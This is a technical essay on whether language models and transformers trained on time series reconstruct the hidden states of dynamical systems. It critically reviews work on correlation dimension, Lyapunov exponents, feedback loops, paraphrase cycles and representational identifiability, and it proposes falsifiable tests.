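For each possible token, the pairs $(x_t, x_{t+1})$ form a bent copy of the original set with the same dimension. The vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many copies, and their union also has that dimension. Belief states for a random source such as Mess3 follow this kind of update, so Mess3 would pass the delay test too. It would also produce the shift to the right, because two stacked vectors are close only if all their parts are close.

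A more direct test would take two positions where the model's predictions are nearly equal, add the same words to both contexts, and compare the new predictions. The Random–Random–XOR source would fail this test, because its two possible first bits give identical predictions that diverge once the second bit is added. If natural text often behaved this way, a single vector of predictions would not be enough to determine later predictions, whatever its dimension.

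### Noise can have a finite dimension

A small, finite correlation dimension does not prove that a signal comes from a strange attractor, although many researchers once thought it did. *Finite correlation dimension for stochastic systems with power-law spectra* (Provenzale and Osborne, 1989) gives a counterexample using *coloured noise*, a random signal in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. The signal has a power-law spectrum and random phases, yet its estimated correlation dimension is finite (Provenzale et al., 1992, *Distinguishing between low dimensional dynamics*).

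A random walk shows how this can happen. After $n$ steps, its typical distance from the start is proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, so it stays within a distance $r$ of any point it visits for about $r^2$ steps. In a space with many dimensions it rarely comes back, so nearly all of a point's close neighbours are from just before or just after it. Their number grows as $r^2$, so the estimated dimension is 2. More generally, if the typical distance grows as $n^H$, the estimated dimension is $1/H$. A random path with $H \approx 0.15$ would give 6.5.

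Something like this seems to happen in the language data. Du and Tanaka-Ishii fed models repetitions of short patterns such as "ab". An exact cycle is a finite set of points with dimension zero, but the measured dimensions averaged 1.83. They interpret a value near 2 as a sign that the model's internal state moves like a random walk.

One remedy is to ignore pairs of points that are close in time. For noise with a power-law spectrum this leaves no pairs, and according to *Some comments on the correlation dimension of 1/f^α noise*, the output is then "a plea for more data". Du and Tanaka-Ishii's formula counts every pair. Their default fit uses only the closest 10,000 or so of the 200 million pairs in an article, which is fewer than the number of adjacent positions. They also report that small distances tend to pick out local similarities, a word or so apart. Repeating the fit without pairs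 from the same passage would be easy and much more informative.

*Surrogate data* provide a fairer comparison than shuffled text. The standard method uses a Fourier transform to split the series into waves of different frequencies, keeps each wave's strength, randomises its phase and adds the waves back together. The result has the same correlations over time as the original but is otherwise random. *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests* describes a version that also keeps the distribution of values. If the original series has about the same dimension as its surrogates, the dimension is not evidence of anything more than correlated noise. In *A non subjective approach to the GP algorithm for analysing noisy time series*, the Lorenz and Rössler systems differ clearly from their surrogates, while coloured noise does not.

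Du and Tanaka-Ishii compared real text with independent Gaussian noise and with shuffled text. As *Local Analysis of Dissipative Dynamical Systems* explains, shuffling tests only whether the data are uncorrelated noise, and English text clearly isn't. The rotation counts across layers in Llama 3.1 8B had a similar weakness. For vectors, the surrogates should use the same random phases in every coordinate, to preserve the correlations between tokens' probabilities. Even then, the test can also reject the noise hypothesis when a series' statistics change over time, as *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity* shows. The statistics of a long article probably change as it moves from one topic to another.

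### How many points does a dimension need?

A record of $N$ points has about $N^2/2$ pairs. On an attractor of dimension $D$, roughly $10^{-D}$ of them lie within a tenth of the attractor's diameter. To find any such pairs, we need $N^2$ to be at least about $10^D$, which gives the limit that Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle proposed:

$$D_{\max} \approx 2\log_{10} N.$$

*Estimating fractal dimensions* (2021) gives the example that 10,000 points allow dimension estimates up to 8. The table applies the limit to Du and Tanaka-Ishii's data and to a single pass through Llama 3.1 8B.

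| Series | Points | Largest measurable dimension | Reported dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy article | 20,000 | 8.6 | 3.1 to 9.3 |
| Book, in one of eight languages | 10,000 | 8.0 | 3.4 to 8.4 |
| Continued list of random names | At most 1,024 | 6.0 | 3.5 to 8.9 |
| Residual stream across half-layers | 64 | 3.6 | None |

The average of 6.5 is within the limit, but the values above 10 for shuffled text exceed it, so they show that the curve is steep without giving a dimension. The same is true of the values for four of the eight models in the name-list test. In that test, models with a higher estimated dimension tended to score better on a benchmark of long-text writing (a rank correlation of 0.95), so the slope may still be a useful indicator of quality even though it doesn't measure the size of an attractor.

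An estimate within the limit can still be unreliable. *Estimating fractal dimensions* cites a stricter rule, $N \approx 10^{2+0.4D}$, which requires about 40,000 points for a dimension of 6.5. The fit also covers a narrow range of distances. With a slope of 6.5, the distance grows by a factor of only 2.9 as $C(r)$ grows by a factor of 1,000, from 10 pairs to 10,000, and many curves look straight over so short a range.

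Short records are an even bigger problem for claims about individual attention heads. Project Navi's *Takens' Embedding & Attractor Reconstruction* describes a tool that records one number per head for each generated token, measuring how far the head's output differs from that of a simpler form of attention. The page calls this "reconstructing an attractor" and cites Takens' guarantee. But the records are only tens to hundreds of steps long, and the delay vectors have three entries, which by the $k > 2D$ rule is enough only for attractors of dimension below 1.5. The tool then reduces each vector to the rank order of its entries, leaving six possible patterns. The context also grows during generation, so there is no fixed rule on a fixed state space.

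In a pilot, the patterns were more varied for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and about a third of the 1,024 heads showed a sizeable difference. The finding may be useful, but it doesn't depend on Takens' theorem, since you can count rank orders in any series. Project Navi acknowledges that the pilot doesn't prove the interpretation and plans to test it on artificial sources.

### Exponents across layers

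In *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Li, Leng and colleagues (2025) define a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" for a pass through the network. They changed one number in one token's vector at a chosen layer and measured the resulting changes at the next layer. These were mostly smaller than the original change in early layers and larger in late ones, which they interpret as a sign of chaotic regions deep in the network.

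The state is the stack of vectors at all positions, and the map changes at every layer. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the finite number of layers, but still call language models chaotic systems. The growth of a disturbance over one layer can't establish that. The vectors also grow by about 8% per layer in most of the network, so a disturbance that stayed the same size relative to them would count as divergent. Li and colleagues also report that accuracy fell by more than 20% when they set the smallest 5% of activations to zero, but they did this at every layer, so it isn't a small change in starting conditions.

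In a different model, Jaca and colleagues instead found that small disturbances grew in the first few layers, levelled off and then shrank near the end. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, uses Lyapunov exponents explicitly limited to a finite number of layers. In the Pythia models, training made each layer stretch disturbances more, but the directions stretched by successive layers became less aligned.

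A disturbance grows steadily only if each layer stretches the direction that the previous layer produced. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) does not account for this alignment. It defines the exponent as the logarithm of the largest possible stretch in a single step, then replaces that quantity with a linear function of entropy. Measurements by Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, show that the single-step figure can be very misleading. In one model, it averaged about 3.0 per step when the system was chaotic and 2.6 when it was periodic. The true exponent was typically 0.3 in the chaotic cases, and periodic motion has no positive exponent.

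### Exponents along generated text

Jaca and colleagues looked for chaos over time by adding tiny random changes to the token vectors of a prompt and letting DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generate its answer with greedy decoding. The state is the context window, and the update rule is fixed as long as the window slides.

In about 90% of cases, the original and altered runs chose identical tokens at first, and their hidden vectors sometimes moved closer together. Then one token differed and the runs separated abruptly. Jaca and colleagues conclude that this jump prevents a robust estimate of the Lyapunov exponent, but they still regard the behaviour as a sign of chaos.

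A threshold in token choice could explain the separation just as well. As long as both runs choose the same token, they receive the same new input and differ only because of the altered prompt. They separate when the two most likely tokens are so close in probability that this small difference reverses their order. When the researchers restricted attention to a medium-sized window, the prompt left the window before this happened, and the runs never separated.

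The two explanations predict different effects from halving the initial disturbance. If the disturbance grows exponentially, the first different token is delayed by a fixed amount, $\ln 2/\lambda$. If that token simply appears when a near-tie occurs, the delay before it should roughly double. Rounding also complicates the comparison, because the disturbances were about as large as the rounding floor that Jaca and colleagues found in the model's 16-bit arithmetic.

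### A feedback loop with a fixed rule

Jones avoids both the growing context and the jump between tokens by changing how the model generates. After a fixed prompt, the model reads a single vector $x$ and computes next-token probabilities. Instead of choosing a token, the software averages all the token vectors, weighted by those probabilities, and feeds the average back in place of $x$:

$$F(x) = \sum_v p_v(x)\, e_v,$$

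where $e_v$ is the vector for token $v$. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the state is therefore a list of 896 numbers, and the rule never changes. Of the systems measured here, this one comes closest to meeting the assumptions of the embedding theorems, although the update may not be invertible.

This loop can be chaotic. Jones varied the temperature and the strength of a fixed push to the model's activations. In one region, 30% of the combinations met the criterion for chaos, and about three quarters of a sample of these remained chaotic for 100,000 steps. Other settings gave exact cycles, and a computer-assisted proof showed that one eight-step cycle exists and attracts nearby states. Two attractors can also coexist. At a temperature of about 0.70, with the same push, the model repeated either "The existence" or "is it", depending on where it started.

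Jones also identified a way to get a false positive. If rounding adds noise of relative size $\sigma$ at each step and the displaced copy starts at a distance $\varepsilon$, the measured exponent is roughly

$$\max\!\left\{\lambda,\; \ln\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

With $\sigma = 10^{-5}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, even a system that settles to a fixed point would appear to have an exponent of about 2.6. Early tests on a 70-billion-parameter model produced errors of this kind. A real exponent doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so Jones compared results at different values of $\varepsilon$ and calculated the growth from exact derivatives. The two methods agreed to within 0.0041.

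These results don't apply to ordinary generation, which Jones describes as a different system. Chaos in the loop also didn't predict worse answers to multiplication problems in ordinary sampled text, after adjustment for the problems' difficulty.

### Repetition loops and paraphrase cycles

Because the state in ordinary generation is an ever-growing context, a repetition loop is, as Farid points out, a cycle only in the most recent tokens. Sampling also means that the model can always leave. If the repeated token leads its best competitor by a score difference $\Delta$, the chance of escape at each step is about $e^{-\Delta/T}$ at temperature $T$. Escaping within $N$ tokens therefore requires a temperature of roughly

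$$T \approx \frac{\Delta}{\ln N}.$$

For $\Delta = 5$, this is 1.09 for 100 tokens and 0.54 for 10,000. Farid found this dependence in GPT-2 and Pythia, where $\Delta$ also grew as the loop went on and then levelled off. So the model might eventually leave a loop that looks permanent in a short sample.

Repeated paraphrasing has a better-defined state. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The state is the current version of the sentence, and the rule that updates it is the model with a fixed prompt. The rule is partly random, but they generated ten candidates each round and kept the most probable, which removes much of the variety.

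The versions tended to alternate between two forms. Wang and colleagues measured this by subtracting from 1 the average edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama3-70B scored 0.60. An exact cycle would score 1, but so would a sentence that stopped changing. Their comparison of all pairs of rounds is better evidence, because it shows that versions from even rounds resemble each other, as do versions from odd rounds.

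The alternation persisted when Wang and colleagues switched between four prompts or four models. Switching changes the map, so the pattern can't be a cycle of one particular map. They suggest that different models favour similar wordings and that cycles arise whenever a task can be reversed. Polishing and clarifying text also scored high. Translation scored highest, at 0.87, but this is weak evidence because translating back and forth returns to the same language every second round by design.

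## Does the framing make predictions that could fail?

Takens' theorem is proven, so experiments can only test whether a particular transformer behaves as the theorem describes, meaning that training gives it an internal vector that embeds the state of the source. A useful prediction must follow from this claim and the theorems, be capable of failing, and go beyond what a simpler account already implies. The prediction that longer windows give better forecasts doesn't meet the last requirement, because anyone would expect that without the theory.

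### The rival account

The main rival explanation is that training keeps whatever information about the past helps the model predict and discards the rest. The probability of a long passage is the product of its next-token probabilities, so good next-token prediction carries over to longer stretches. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) formalises this with *distinguishers*, which are tests that use the next $k$ tokens to tell a model's text from real text. If the two distributions of text are close enough in KL divergence, no such test has more than a small advantage. Long-range coherence is therefore not evidence of reconstruction, since the rival explanation also predicts it, without attractors or embeddings.

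The two accounts agree for some training objectives. If a model had to output the next five noise-free Lorenz readings from a single internal vector, that vector would generically have to determine the state, because the five readings do. The accounts differ when training rewards only predicting the next reading, because the model can then use the same vector for two states that share a next reading without increasing its loss.

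The clearest case of this kind is the cylinder-flow experiment by Duthé and colleagues, in which the model's vectors failed to separate flows with different Reynolds numbers. This favours the rival account, though imperfectly, because the model's errors grew towards both ends of the range of Reynolds numbers, so the information it discarded would have been somewhat useful.

### Enough readings and enough coordinates

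If the attractor has dimension $D$, its state should become decodable as the number of readings rises from $D$ to just above $2D$. For the Lorenz attractor, two readings cannot determine the state, three or four should determine it except in rare cases, and five should always determine it. The test has to decode the whole state, because a single hidden variable can be decodable from fewer readings. For example, two readings of $x$ already give a good estimate of $y$.

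The rival account also implies a threshold, since no method can recover information the window lacks, so the informative comparison is between the thresholds for the raw window and the model's internal vector. Researchers could train models on one to eight noise-free readings and apply the same decoder to the window, the trained model's vector and an untrained model's vector. If decoding from the trained model's vector required many more readings than decoding from the window, compression would have merged states. Between $D$ and $2D$ readings, decoding errors should cluster at the states that share a delay vector, which researchers can identify in advance from the source's equations.

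The evidence so far is thin. The model of two masses on springs needed four readings, as Kalman's rank condition for linear systems implies. Duthé and colleagues also used five readings throughout for two nonlinear systems, the Van der Pol oscillator and the Chafee–Infante equation. They write that these experiments confirm that $2d+1$ readings are sufficient, but the experiments can't reveal a threshold because the window length never varied.

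Too few coordinates should also force states to merge. The mathematics here is more general than Takens' theorem: a continuous one-to-one map cannot fit a set into a space that is too small for its shape. The rival account also implies losses when a model is too narrow, so a good test would vary the shape of the attractor and keep its dimension fixed. Two sources would do:

- **A frictionless pendulum released with various swings.** Its states fill a flat ring, which is two-dimensional and fits in a plane.
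- **Two clocks with unrelated periods, with a camera that records a weighted sum of their angles.** Their joint states form the surface of a doughnut, which is also two-dimensional but doesn't fit in a plane.

A model of width 2 could in principle represent every state of the pendulum separately, but not every state of the clocks. An account based only on how much information is useful gives no reason to expect this difference. The model might also send nearly identical windows to distant vectors, so researchers should look for abrupt jumps as well as merged states. They would need an MLP or several heads before the narrow layer, because a single head also limits the number of coordinates.

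The Van der Pol model of width 1 had to merge states for this reason. The Chafee–Infante result is weaker support than it looks. Duthé and colleagues trained ten models at each width. None of the models of width 2 clearly spread the states over a surface, while nine of the models of width 3 did. But two wave amplitudes are enough to label every state on that surface, so the surface fits in a plane. The failures at width 2 therefore came from training, and the theory did not predict them.

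### A sensor with a symmetry

If a sensor shares a symmetry of the source, some pairs of states have identical records forever. The Lorenz variable $z$ is such a sensor, because it has the same value at $(x, y, z)$ and $(-x, -y, z)$. The framing therefore predicts that, for a Lorenz model trained on $z$ alone, a decoder should get the sign of $x$ right only half the time, however long the window is. The decoder should still recover $x^2$, $y^2$ and $xy$, which are the same for both states. The third Lorenz equation gives $xy = \dot z + \beta z$, and further derivatives of $z$ supply the squares.

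On any account, the decoder should fail to find the sign, because the data don't contain it, so a success would point to a leak in the experiment. To distinguish between the accounts, researchers could replace the sensor $z$ with $z + \varepsilon x$ and shrink $\varepsilon$. Without noise, a typical sensor of this kind distinguishes the two states however small $\varepsilon$ is, so a model that embeds the state should keep the sign. On the rival account, the model should drop the sign once keeping it hardly improves the forecast. Applying the same decoder to the raw window would show whether the sign was still recoverable in practice. Neither Ostrow and colleagues nor Duthé and colleagues tried this. Ostrow and colleagues trained on $x$, and the sensor Duthé and colleagues used on the Chafee–Infante line doesn't share the equation's symmetry.

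### Editing the state

If a model forecasts from a reconstructed state, changing that state inside the model should change the forecast in the same way that changing the real system's state would change its future. The theorems guarantee only that a suitable function from delay vectors to forecasts exists. The more interesting claim that the model computes its forecast from a reconstructed state goes beyond the theorems.

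For the Lorenz system with readings 0.01 time units apart, the framing predicts that increasing the decoded $z$ by 10 would lower the forecast by 0.05 when $x = 10$, raise it by 0.05 when $x = -10$ and leave it unchanged when $x = 0$. These effects are small compared with the noise in the training data, but researchers can measure them precisely because the model's output is a fixed function of its internal vector. The rival account allows for the same response but implies that it could be weak or absent, because using $z$ reduces the one-step error so little.

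Three details of the design matter:

1. The edit should change only the decoded $z$. Replacing the whole vector with one from another moment would prove nothing, since a one-layer model would simply output the forecast for that moment.
2. The training data should include trajectories that have not yet settled. On the attractor, $x$ and $y$ leave only a few possible values of $z$, so changing $z$ alone produces a state that the model has never had to represent. Ostrow and colleagues discarded the first 100 steps of every run, which removes exactly the data this test needs.
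3. Random edits of the same size should not produce the same pattern.

This kind of edit has yet to succeed on a variable that the model never received.

### Two models of one system

Suppose one model sees only $x$ and another sees only $y$. If their internal vectors are embeddings $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ of the same set of states, then $\Phi_2\circ\Phi_1^{-1}$ is a smooth, invertible map from the first model's vectors to the second's, and noise-free data should allow accurate prediction in both directions. This may be the best of the five predictions, because the rival account, in which each model keeps only what it needs to predict its next value, implies a different result. To first order, predicting the next $x$ requires only $x$ and $y$, while predicting the next $y$ also requires $z$. Under the rival account, the $y$ model's vectors should therefore predict the $x$ model's vectors better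 than the reverse.

A third model trained on $z$ would be a useful check. Its vectors can't encode the sign of $x$, so a map should exist from the $x$ model to the $z$ model but not in the other direction. Other controls would be untrained models and two models given unrelated Lorenz trajectories.

*Invertible generalized synchronization* (2018) provides a partial precedent. It studies recurrent networks whose state, when driven by a chaotic signal, becomes an invertible function of the source's state. In one experiment, a 2,000-node network received the sum of a Lorenz and a Rössler signal, and the researchers trained its outputs to separate them. If two networks encode the same source in this invertible way, there must be an invertible map between their states. The corresponding test on transformers, with different observed variables, still needs to be done.

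*Convergent cross mapping*, which George Sugihara and colleagues introduced in 2012, is a natural tool for this. It was designed to find out whether two variables, $X$ and $Y$, belong to the same dynamical system:

1. Form delay vectors from the record of $Y$.
2. For a given moment, find the most similar vectors and note when they occurred.
3. Average the values of $X$ at those times and compare the result with the true value of $X$.
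4. Repeat this with longer and longer records.

If the history of $Y$ identifies the state, longer records contain closer matches, so the estimates improve until they level off. Inference can run from effect to cause. For example, if sea temperature affects sardines but sardines don't affect the temperature, the sardine record contains traces of the temperature, so one can estimate temperature from sardines but not the reverse. Stark's theorem about drivers and responses has the same asymmetry. However, if the driver is so strong that the response becomes a function of the driver's state, estimation can work both ways.

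To compare two transformers, researchers would run the test on the models' internal vectors instead of delay vectors. They should also run it on the raw windows, which pass whenever the embedding theorem applies. A good score for trained models means little if untrained models score as well.

### Comparing the dynamics

Cross mapping needs two records of the same events. *Dynamical similarity analysis* (DSA) drops this requirement and compares update rules. In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed it as a test for *conjugacy*. Two systems with update rules $f$ and $g$ are conjugate if a continuous, invertible relabelling $h$ of states satisfies

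$$h\circ f = g\circ h.$$

Stepping forward and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then stepping forward. DSA forms delay vectors from each system's recorded activity, reduces them to their main directions and fits a matrix, $A_x$ or $A_y$, that predicts the next reduced vector. It then searches for the rotation or reflection $C$ that makes the matrices most alike:

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C}\;\lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1}\rVert_F,$$

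where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

In their main test, the researchers trained 240 recurrent networks to remember the latest pulse on each of three channels. The networks all store the eight possible memories as stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube, but the shapes of their trajectories differ. Comparing these shapes grouped the networks by architecture. DSA, however, gave distances near zero between networks, and a classifier using those distances identified the architecture barely better than chance.

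Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, show that a small DSA distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy. A nonlinear relabelling can stretch some regions and squeeze others, and a rotation of the fitted matrices may not be able to undo that. They took a simple system that shrinks towards a fixed point and rewrote it in wavy coordinates. The two versions were conjugate by construction, but the DSA distance, divided by the square root of the matrix size, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8.

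The opposite error can occur even with perfect, infinite-dimensional operators in place of the fitted matrices. Sequences of fair coin tosses and of rolls of a fair three-sided die give operators that match under a generalised rotation. The systems aren't conjugate, because $2^n$ coin sequences repeat every $n$ steps, compared with $3^n$ die sequences. Godara and colleagues propose searching only over alignments that come from relabelling the states. This worked much better in their tests, but they supplied a family of relabellings that contained the right one.

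DSA also assumes an autonomous system, but a transformer receives a new reading or token at every step. *InputDSA* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) adapts DSA to systems with inputs by fitting $x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t$ and comparing the internal rule $A$ and the effect $B$ of the inputs $u_t$ separately. This helps with recurrent networks, but fixed matrices may describe a transformer poorly, because the vector at one position isn't a complete state and attention changes with the text. When two models read the same trajectory, fitting a map between their simultaneous vectors is simpler and tests the prediction more directly.

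### Agreement without reconstruction

Two language models trained on the same text may have similar internal vectors for a reason that involves no hidden state. Let $f(x)$ be the final vector for context $x$ and $g(y)$ the output vector for token $y$. The softmax then gives

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$$

for any reference token $y_0$. Suppose that a second model, with vectors $f'$ and $g'$ of the same width $d$, assigns the same probabilities in every context. Choose $d$ tokens whose differences $g(y)-g(y_0)$ are linearly independent, and make these differences the columns of a matrix $L$, with $L'$ for the second model. Then $L^{\top}f(x) = L'^{\top}f'(x)$, and so

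$$f(x) = (L^{\top})^{-1}L'^{\top} f'(x).$$

A single matrix converts one model's vectors into the other's. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) extends this to models of different widths, where the linear relation holds between the parts of the vectors that affect the output. The models must share a vocabulary.

This *identifiability* result predicts a linear map, which is much more specific than the smooth map that embedding theory predicts, and it holds whether or not the source has an attractor. Agreement between two models trained on the same data is therefore no evidence for reconstruction. The two-sensor test is worth doing because models trained on $x$ and $y$ predict different quantities, so the result doesn't apply to them.

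The linear relation can fail when the models' probabilities are only nearly equal. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of models whose KL divergence is arbitrarily small but whose vectors have no linear relation. It also reports dissimilar vectors in image classifiers with similar accuracy. A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), proves that the vectors must be close to linearly related if the models' scores for each token are close. KL divergence also limits the differences in scores, but very loosely. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a smallest probability of $10^{-10}$ and a KL divergence of 0.001 nats, the bound allows a typical difference of about 650 per token, although the assumption about the smallest probability already rules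 out differences above about 46.

These results concern the final vector. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to earlier layers, where two models with the same outputs should agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, plus an error. If the later layers stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, the bound on this error is proportional to $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. A distortion of 1% makes this square root 0.14, and there is no bound if the later layers map different vectors to the same one.

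Nelson and colleagues also distinguish whether repeated training runs agree with each other from whether they recover the true hidden variables. Two models could agree perfectly and both fail to recover the Reynolds number, so a test of reconstruction has to compare each model with the source as well as with the other model.

### How the framing can escape refutation

The theorem covers only "generic" sensors, so one can explain almost any failure by saying that the sensor might be an exception. Success with fewer than $2d+1$ readings doesn't contradict the theorem either, since $2d+1$ readings are sufficient but not always necessary. If a model fails with more than $2d+1$, one can blame noise, a short record or poor training. Duthé and colleagues describe the overlapping cycles in their cylinder experiment as "consistent with, but also refines, the delay-embedding interpretation". The overlap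 is indeed consistent with the theorem, which concerns the window. But separate cycles would also have supported the interpretation, so neither outcome could have counted against it.

Researchers can rule out most of these explanations for a failure before they see the results. Under the fractal version of the theorem, a polynomial sensor with random coefficients has probability zero of being exceptional, so exceptional sensors can't explain why twenty random ones all fail. If a decoder recovers the state from the raw window, noise and short records can't explain the failure either. If a comparable decoder then fails on the internal vector, that model has not embedded the state in a usable form.

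The lower limits are stricter than the upper ones. A smooth embedding of the Lorenz attractor needs at least three coordinates, regardless of the sensor or the quality of training, so an apparent embedding in two would mean the test was flawed.

### Which predictions apply to language models?

Most of these tests depend on knowing the source's equations or at least its dimension, so they make most sense for physical time series.

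| Prediction | Physical time series | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| The state becomes decodable at a threshold number of readings | Testable when the attractor's dimension is known | No known dimension gives a threshold, and beliefs may sharpen gradually |
| Too few coordinates merge states | Testable in deliberately narrow models | Testable in toy models, but widths in the thousands make the limit irrelevant for small hidden sources |
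| A symmetric sensor causes permanent confusions | The equations identify the confused states | Hidden states that always produce the same text remain indistinguishable, with no need for embedding theory |
| Different sensors give smoothly related vectors | Follows if both models embed the state | Accounts of the same events in two languages offer an analogy, but no embedding theorem covers them |
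| Editing the state changes forecasts correctly | The equations give the correct change | Testable when researchers choose the hidden source |

The editing test carries over best. In the Random–Random–XOR source, the first bit doesn't affect the probabilities for the second, but it determines the third once the second is known. Researchers could reverse the first bit in a model's internal vectors and leave the text unchanged. They would have to edit every layer from which later positions could read the original bit. The prediction for the second bit should then stay the same, and the prediction for the third should flip. That result would show that the model uses information its next prediction doesn't need, and it would support the belief-state account, since this source is random and its tokens are discrete.
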